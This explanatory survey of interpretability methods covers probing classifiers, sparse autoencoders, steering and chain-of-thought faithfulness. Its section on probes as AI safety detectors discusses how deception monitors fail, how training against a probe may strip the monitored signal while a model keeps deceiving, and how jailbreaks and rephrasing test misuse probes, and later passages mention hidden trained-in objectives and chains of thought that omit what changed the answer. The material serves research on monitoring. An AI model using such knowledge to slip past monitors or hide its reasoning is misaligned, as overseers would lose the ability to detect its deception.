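Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations *R* reduce uncertainty about a label *T*:

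- *I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For English parts of speech, *H*(*T*) was estimated at 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits. By that estimate, the activations supply at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. A worse probe would leave more uncertainty and underestimate this information, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds structure in the activations and one that learns the task.

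BERT almost certainly produces different activations for different sentences, so in principle someone could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By this argument, a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT supplied more information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. In several others, including Basque and Turkish, it appeared to supply less, which their own theory rules out. They explained that the probes had too little training data to extract all the information. So even their experiment measured how easy the information was to extract rather than how much was there, a distinction Alain and Bengio had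 already drawn with their lion example. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

They also criticized control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. They asked why anyone should penalize a probe for memorizing, when memorizing words is part of knowing a language. This is a fair objection if the goal is to measure how much grammar a probe can recover, but it is weaker if the goal is to learn whether the network used the rest of the sentence to work out a word's role, because a probe that memorized each word's usual role could score well either way.

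A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed a way to measure ease of extraction in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that a probe assigns to that label. This is about 0.15 bits if *p* is 0.9, and 1 bit if *p* is 0.5.

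Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without compressing them. Both then train identical probes on that batch, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain after every batch until Bob has all the labels:

- code length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − (sum of log₂ *p* over all later labels)

*K* is the number of possible labels and *t*₁ is the size of the first batch. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the probe learns the pattern early and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. With random labels, the number of bits per label stays high for longer, because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has seen that word.

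Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe, with these results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task (kilobits) | Code length, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Code length therefore shows the extra effort needed to fit random labels without a search for a suitably weak probe, and Voita and Titov found that it varied little across ten probe designs. Researchers still have to decide what it means for one layer to represent grammar better than another, because layer 1 has the shorter code for real labels while layer 2 has the higher selectivity.

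### Encoded but not used

Even a perfectly designed probe would not resolve the second doubt. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested it with networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network on ordinary sentence pairs and a second on the same number of pairs, all in the past tense. Because tense never varied in the second set, it could not help that network with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present.

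The probe scored 82.9% on the first network and 82.8% on the second, against 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors that both networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was nearly the same whether or not tense could help. They had also kept the verb forms in the training and test sets separate, so the probe could not have memorized them. A control task would not catch this problem, because the information really is in the activations.

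Ravichander and colleagues had networks compare the first letters of two strings in an artificial language, and inserted the letter *c* at random places later in the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. They concluded that probes should not be used "to pinpoint the information a model is relying upon".

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a piece of information by removing it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions the probe used from the activations, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

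Removing directions can do damage whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Property | Probe | Word prediction, unedited | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
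| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find where phrases start from BERT's activations, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Removing information about parts of speech hurt predictions much more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions in the activations. Removing 738 random directions hurt predictions almost as much.

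Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. This shows that users can't infer importance from accuracy, though six properties are too few to prove that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase result doesn't rule out that BERT uses phrase boundaries, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that it might use them in earlier layers. In the more usual test, where BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

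### A survey and a tutorial that taught the limits

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), the first survey of research on BERT, was posted in February 2020, during this dispute, and later revised. It reviews more than 150 studies and reports many probing results as facts about what BERT knows. For example, it states that BERT encodes information about entity types and semantic roles, since probes can detect it.

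But it also has a section on limitations, which quotes an earlier warning that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". The revised text covers the work of Pimentel, Voita and Elazar, and recommends studying what BERT relies on. In one of its examples, probes identified types of names in BERT's activations with high accuracy, yet replacing the names in a text changed 85% of BERT's predictions about which expressions refer to the same thing.

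The main teaching event was a tutorial on July 5, 2020, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP). In their proposal, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) noted that no tutorial at the field's main conferences had covered the topic, and promised to discuss the "specific limitations and shortcomings" of current methods.

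The slides by Belinkov and colleagues explain probes and show results from machine translation, followed by 19 consecutive pages headed "Probing Classifiers: Limitations", counting those that add a few lines to the previous page. Belinkov and colleagues first discuss what to compare a probe's accuracy with, such as random features, simpler word vectors, a model built specifically for the task, or a control task. They then discuss the choice of probe, presenting the usual advice to keep it linear alongside Pimentel's argument for the best possible probe and Voita and Titov's use of code length. They answer "Not necessarily" when asking whether Pimentel's proof makes probing obsolete, because people still want to know how easily a model's information can be extracted.

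The last and longest part of the slides covers correlation and causation. A probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but this correlation isn't directly linked to the model's behavior. The slides therefore describe experiments that change the activations. In one, Bau and colleagues altered individual units in a translation network and changed the tense of the translation from past to present in 67% of attempts. For gender and number, they succeeded in only 20% to 30%.

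The toolkit came first, in 2018, but the tutorial followed Hewitt and Liang's critique by only ten months and the papers on information and code length by about three. This order is the reverse of what careless teaching would predict. The probing slides don't cite the papers by Ravichander and Elazar, which were one or two months old, but they make the same point with earlier studies. It surely helped that Belinkov co-wrote one of the newer papers.

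### What later users kept

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method, assigning a random part of speech to each unique word in its data set. It says that selectivity "isolates the contribution of model-encoded linguistic knowledge", which is a stronger claim than Hewitt and Liang made. Selectivity compares a probe with only one kind of memorization, so it doesn't rule out every other way the probe could succeed.

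*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a case where selectivity seemed to fail as a measure. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The activations may also contribute, because they help a probe recognize each word.

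A survey can also teach control tasks without the detail that makes them work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains control tasks and gives the correct formula for selectivity. But it describes the control as assigning "random labels to inputs", without mentioning that each word must keep the same label wherever it appears. If a reader follows this literally and gives every input its own random label, nothing the probe memorizes in training will help it with new inputs, so its control accuracy will be at chance however powerful it is. With two equally common labels, any probe that scores 95% on the real task would then get a selectivity of 45 points, even if it could memorize the labels in a correct control task.

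*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control task properly. Its probes use a language model's internal states at different positions in a chain of thought to predict whether copying a state into another run of the model will recover an answer. Copying works more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

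The paper uses two controls to test whether the probes detect only position. In one, all the states at a position get the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the position. In the other, the real labels are shuffled among the states at each position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. The paper measures selectivity as the real probe's score minus the control probe's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers it focuses on had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for a LLaMA model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

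These four works can't show how common such checks are, since people who skip the checks have no reason to discuss them. Control tasks may have remained in use because they follow a set procedure and produce a number that fits in a table. The distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses is at least as important, but testing it takes a separate experiment.

### Probes as detectors in AI safety

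AI safety researchers also use probes to monitor models as they run. They train a probe to detect deception, or a request for help with something dangerous. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Some researchers train the probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations.

Several of the old caveats matter less when a probe is used as an alarm, because it can work well even if the model never uses the signal it detects. Ravichander and colleagues allowed for something similar. They criticized using probes to diagnose how a model does its task, but thought probes could still show what information its activations offer for later use.

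Probe size also matters less when the goal is to detect deception. If a large probe catches more deception in new situations, there is no reason to prefer a small one, so Pimentel's advice to use the best available probe makes more sense here than it did in linguistics. But testing a probe in new situations requires more than new examples from the same data set.

Suppose a team instructs a model to lie in half of its test conversations and to be honest in the rest, and a probe distinguishes the two 99% of the time. The probe may have detected the instruction to lie, or a tone the model adopts when it plays a role, instead of dishonesty. Testing on more conversations of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because they contain the same cue. Conneau's tense task had a milder version of this problem, since a probe could rely on the other verbs in the sentence.

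A better test would include both cases in which the model deceived someone without being told to and cases in which it was honestly mistaken, but these are hard to label. Linguists can read a sentence and agree on its parts of speech, but the team can't identify a lie just by reading a false statement. They also need to know whether the model had the correct information and gave a false answer anyway, which is roughly what they wanted to use the probe to find out.

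Misuse is easier to evaluate. People can usually recognize a request for help writing malware, for example, from its text and label it. But attackers will rephrase their requests, so a team needs test cases written by people trying to get past the probe.

The two controls from the chain-of-thought study would help with both kinds of detector. A team could give each test scenario a random label to see how well a probe recognizes scenarios, then shuffle the real labels within each scenario. A probe that beats the second control can separate deceptive from honest answers in the same scenario. That would rule out many shortcuts, but it can't correct wrong labels.

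When a behavior is rare, even a well-tested probe can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Its accuracy on a test set that is half deceptive would not reveal this problem.

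When a linear probe fails to find a property, the model may still represent it. The information could be in a form that the probe can't read, or in a layer that nobody checked. This caveat is more serious in safety work than in linguistics. A linguist who gets this result has a failed experiment, but a company that treats it as evidence that a model is honest may release a deceptive one.

Whether a model uses the information a probe detects, or merely encodes it, also matters when developers act on the probe. Deleting a "deception direction" to make a model honest will work only if the model relies on that direction. If developers train a model not to trigger the probe, a signal the model doesn't need may be the easiest for training to remove. BERT predicted words as well as before after losing its information about phrase boundaries. A model might similarly lose the signal its developers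 were monitoring and still deceive people.

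## Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties its designer thought of, because someone has to label examples of them first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to rewrite a model's activations using only a few features at a time, out of thousands or even millions. A feature here is a pattern across many activations, whereas in LIME and SHAP it is a part of the input. Researchers hoped these features would match the concepts a model uses, including ones nobody had thought to probe for.

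### Why single units are hard to read

A single unit (or neuron) in a language model often responds to unrelated things, so the obvious way to read a network, noting which texts activate each unit, often fails. In *Lecture 14* of a university course on natural language processing, Peters used the word "base" as an example. One number in a model's activations might respond to a strong base in chemistry, second base in baseball and the base of a building. A weighted sum of several numbers may be easier to interpret.

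The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. This works because few concepts occur in any one passage.

Suppose a layer has two activations but stores three concepts, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). A passage that contains the first concept at strength 2 produces the activations (2, 0), and one that contains the third at the same strength produces (−1.2, −1.6). The first activation changes with both concepts, so it doesn't represent either one alone.

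### Encoder, features and decoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations *x* into feature values *h*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from those values. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

- features: *h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)
- reconstruction: *x̂* = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*ₔ
- loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + …)

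Training adjusts only the SAE, not the model. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that discourages activating many features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The decoder's directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

In the example, an encoder that multiplies *x* by each of the three directions turns (2, 0) into 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU makes the last value zero. The decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. The values 2.6, 0.8 and 1 would also rebuild it exactly, but the penalty would be 4.4*λ* instead of 2*λ*, so training favors the simpler answer. If the first and third concepts occur together at strength 2, the activations are (0.8, −1.6). This encoder finds only 0.8 of each concept, and the decoder produces a badly wrong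 reconstruction, (0.32, −0.64). Superposition therefore works only while overlapping concepts rarely appear together.

Some later designs penalize the number of active features instead of the size of their activations. TopK SAEs keep only the largest few values, and JumpReLU SAEs set a value to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. In all of these designs, the training loss rewards reconstructing the model's activations from a few features, but it doesn't reward features for matching concepts that the model or people use.

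### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Software therefore collects passages that activate a feature and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the description, a language model reads it and predicts which of some new passages activate the feature:

- interpretability score = share of passages for which the prediction is correct

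A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that anyone knows how the feature affects the model's output.

An SAE's average interpretability score can also mislead. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagined an SAE in which most features each detect one particular pair of adjacent words, while a few uninterpretable features do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommended giving more weight to features that are active more often.

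Individual labels can be wrong too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### From lecture notes to open tools

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) traces the method to lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. It became popular for language models after two papers in autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. SAE features from a small model scored better than the alternatives on automatic labeling, especially in the early layers. On October 4, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar work on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic researchers extended this work to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet,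 in May 2024.

One of the main tools, TransformerLens, had existed since 2022. It is a library for reading and editing a language model's activations. SAELens, a library for training and analyzing SAEs, followed in 2024. In March of that year, Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature, its label and the texts that activate it, as a platform for SAE research. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. From then on, a user could study features without training an SAE or labeling anything.

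The laboratories were also investing heavily. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

Specialists also wrote about the weaknesses early. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) surveyed the field, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities. Smith and colleagues later referred readers to it for a list of problems with SAEs.

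### Good scores from random networks

The same month, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) evaluated SAEs with the randomization test that critics had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each word's vector in a trained model with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

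A large Llama model then labeled 100 features from each SAE. To score the labels, the team marked tokens in passages, and the Llama model had to use the label to identify which marked tokens really activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did noticeably worse.

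These results are less surprising given that a random network still responds consistently to the same token. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a label that names the word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

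The score failed here, not necessarily the SAE. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and they changed their paper's title from "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers" to one about the failure of the metrics. In a similar comparison in 2023, Bricken's team found that their scores did separate a trained network from a random one. But that network had only one layer, and the result didn't hold for larger models.

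### Detecting known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so Kantamneni and colleagues instead tested SAEs on 113 practical yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 and other probes on 16 or 128 SAE features, choosing the features whose average values differed most between the two answers.

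For each task, the team picked whichever method did best on a set of validation examples, then used fresh examples to test whether including SAE probes among the choices had helped. With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. The team had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, but they gave no average improvement when there were very few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When the team corrupted some training labels, ordinary logistic regression beat SAE probes on average.

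SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English text, but a user would probably have assumed that the feature detected the concept in any language.

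Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one data set, using each feature's highest value anywhere in a passage instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole passage. They were misled like this repeatedly, writing in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger method to compare them with.

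Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test on one safety problem, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other data sets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains.

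An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information, since a linear probe trained on it also did worse than one trained on the original activations.

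Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but didn't call SAEs useless. They had used SAE features to find that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. Fixing this helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

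The two studies agree, but they aren't fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, were authors of both.

### Steering a model

People also use SAE features to steer a model by changing a feature's value while the model generates text. The software encodes the activations, sets the chosen feature to a fixed value and decodes the result. It then adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example with two activations, setting the second feature to 5 would change (2, 0) to (2, 5).

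*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAE steering averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

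AxBench also tested concept detection. SAE features scored 0.695, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A much simpler method scored 0.942. Its detector is the difference between the average activations of texts with the concept and texts without it. This method needs labeled examples of each concept, whereas the SAE features came with labels from Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels may explain some of the low scores.

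Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in May 2026. They labeled features using the tags people put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others got that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but did worse than prompting. When they used 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as weak as AxBench's.

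This is a fair but partial defense of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features that best matched popular topics. Prompting also did better on their topics than on the Neuronpedia labels, so the topics were probably easier. Their result shows that some features steer well when the label is right, but someone who picks a feature by its Neuronpedia label can't count on getting one of these.

Steering also has drawbacks. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (November 2024) found that strengthening features related to refusal could make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini more resistant to jailbreaks, but could also lower its performance on general benchmarks. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "*controlled damage*" and think it is more useful for research than in products. Researchers can use it to confirm a feature's label by showing that the feature changes the output as expected.

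### Discovery instead of detection

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield better probes. The experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind partly agreed, writing that they were no longer sure a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe. But they had also considered failures at other tasks and the shortage of convincing successes. One of them added that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

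Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the test data. An SAE that captured the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the human one, even though it described the model better. He suggested testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test of faithfulness because it wouldn't rely on human labels.

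The main argument for SAEs is now that they help researchers find things they weren't looking for. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which made them misbehave more widely. It compared activations before and after fine-tuning and used an SAE to see which features had changed most, which included features for villains and gaslighting. A probe for villains could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to train one.

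SAEs also need to be compared with other methods when they are used for discovery, and Marks acknowledged two cases in which an alternative worked well. In an auditing game he worked on, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. SAEs looked impressive, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. In another project, his team removed gender bias from a classifier of professions by having people read its SAE features and delete those related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was a good alternative. Marks still thinks SAEs could help where no one can collect data that separates the wanted behavior from the unwanted. For example, a model that says what it believes and a model that says what its user wants to hear may give the same answers on every question people can check.

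Better designs may also fix some of the flaws. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in December 2024, which reduce a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for animals may fail to activate on the word "dog" because a more specific feature activates instead, so anyone relying on the animal feature would miss dogs. The evidence for progress on practical tasks is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing.

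### Where the laboratories stand

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) confirmed that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks practical safety problems and measures progress on them. Nanda advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only after those have failed. Under that rule, an SAE is rarely the first thing to try. Nanda told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

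*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, takes a similar position. It cites AxBench as the kind of comparison the field needs more of, but also lists SAE-based methods for editing models among the techniques with demonstrated uses. It argues that specialized libraries such as TransformerLens require too much expertise for most outsiders. If that is right, SAEs became routine mainly among interpretability researchers, whereas SHAP and heatmaps spread to many other fields.

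### Courses and tools after the critiques

Criticism of SAEs came quickly. In September 2024, six months after Neuronpedia was announced, Chaudhary and Geiger reported that SAE features were worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographic facts. The papers by Heap and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues followed four months later. By comparison, control tasks for probes appeared eighteen months after the SentEval toolkit, and Kumar and colleagues published their critique of SHAP almost three years after the release of its library.

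The open tools probably made it easier for critics to test SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have to train SAEs for their main experiments because they could download Gemma Scope, and AxBench used Neuronpedia's labels.

University teaching did not keep up as well. Peters gave his lecture in autumn 2025, at least six months after the main negative results. His slides explain superposition, SAEs and steering, mostly with material from Anthropic. They list three limitations of LIME and none of SAEs. He was still following the field, since he also covered an Anthropic paper on introspection from the same year.

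Hanna's *Introduction to Interpretability*, a 2025 lecture for another general course, was more careful about some methods than others. In the slides, Hanna tells students that a probe needs control tasks and that information can be extractable without the model using it. The slide on SAEs calls their features "monosemantic", meaning that each has a single meaning, and lists only two drawbacks: SAEs are expensive to train and make assumptions about the data. However, Hanna then shows features that nobody could interpret, and tests the others by changing them and observing the model's behavior. Both lecturers may have said more aloud, but their slides included only the older caveats about LIME and probes, not the newer ones about SAEs.

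Some of the criticism has reached the tools as tests that researchers use to compare SAEs. Neuronpedia hosts SAEBench, a set of these tests from December 2024. One comes from an experiment by Farrell and colleagues, who had found SAEs worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. The tests help people who build SAEs, but someone who only looks up a feature needs a warning beside the label, where the mistakes about Italy and living rooms would mislead them. Smith and colleagues suggested an easy way to see the problem, which is to type any sentence into Neuronpedia and check whether the features that activate have clear explanations. In their experience, many of the explanations don't quite fit.

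## Chain of thought as an explanation

Researchers introduced chain of thought for a purpose other than explanation, but it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, it is already in plain language.

### A technique for getting more answers right

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted models to do better on problems with several steps. For most math problems, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model gave 27. With the worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On one set of word problems, the technique more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

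Wei and colleagues listed four attractions of the technique, including that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", suggesting how it might have reached an answer. They added in brackets that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer "remains an open question", and also left open whether the network was really reasoning.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested models that wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly, so the words before the answer were helping. Each token of a chain becomes input for the tokens that follow, which makes the chain part of the computation, whereas software draws a heatmap from a finished computation. But a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that the model relied on the written steps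 for any particular answer.

The team also read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound. Their soundness isn't evidence that they faithfully describe how the model reached its answers.

### What happened to the caveat

Turpin and colleagues published the main critique in May 2023, sixteen months after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced. They reported that a model's chain of thought can leave out what changed its answer. That September, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented chain-of-thought explanations as an opportunity in its introduction. It described the findings of Turpin and colleagues clearly, but only much later in the paper, in a section on evaluation.

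Other writers stated the claim more firmly than Wei's team had. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper about the gap between the two, says that users "get a window into the thought process" of these models. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that step-by-step reasoning "provides a clear explanation of the reasoning process".

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) first says that chains of thought should be "adequately faithful" because they reflect the model's own reasoning. It then reports Turpin's result as something that can happen when people don't prompt models "properly", and concedes that the explanations may not be faithful. The word "properly" is too reassuring, since a user can easily bias a prompt without realizing it.

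By 2025, lists of interpretability methods regularly included chain of thought. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) covers it alongside feature attribution, probing and attention, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) says it can give more understandable justifications than feature attributions. That is probably true, but being understandable only makes an explanation plausible and doesn't ensure that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

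### A count of 1,000 papers

The evidence that a disputed reading became routine is impressionistic for most of the six methods, but for chain of thought there is a count. For their 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv papers that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers dated from April 30, 2024 to June 5, 2025.

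Software split each paper into passages and retrieved the four most relevant to the team's question. GPT-4o then used those passages to sort the paper into one of three groups. It classified 24.4% of the papers as using chain of thought to make their own system or data set interpretable, 3.4% as only describing chain of thought as interpretable, and 72.2% as doing neither. The headline figure of about 25% excludes the 3.4%.

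| Field | Papers | Made the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 42 | 16 | 38% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Law | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The wording of the question is a weakness because it could have encouraged GPT-4o to find such claims. It began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable, then said that some papers "still" claim it is. Barez and colleagues checked the 100 newest papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83. They put its false positive rate at only 5%, so most of the disagreements were claims it missed or confusions between the two kinds of claim. The total may therefore be too low, which would be unsurprising since GPT-4o saw only four passages per paper. However, Barez and colleagues had already taken a position on whether chain of thought is interpretable, and they report no independent rater.

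The figures for separate fields are much less certain. With 42 medical papers, the usual margin of error runs from about 25% to 53%, so medicine may be no different from the rest. Autonomous driving does stand out, with a range of 44% to 78%. The figure for law is one paper out of four, which is too small a sample to support any conclusion, although the paper's abstract names law among the fields that rely on the claim.

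The count also doesn't quite measure standard practice, because GPT-4o didn't record whether a paper tested its explanations or argued that they were valid. Still, the monthly share ranged from 17% to 37% with no clear decline, and every paper in the sample appeared at least eleven months after Turpin's critique.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Most of the evidence against reading chains as explanations comes from one kind of experiment:

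1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain mentions the hint.

The researcher still has no true explanation to compare the chain of thought with, but she knows one thing that changed the answer, because she added it herself.

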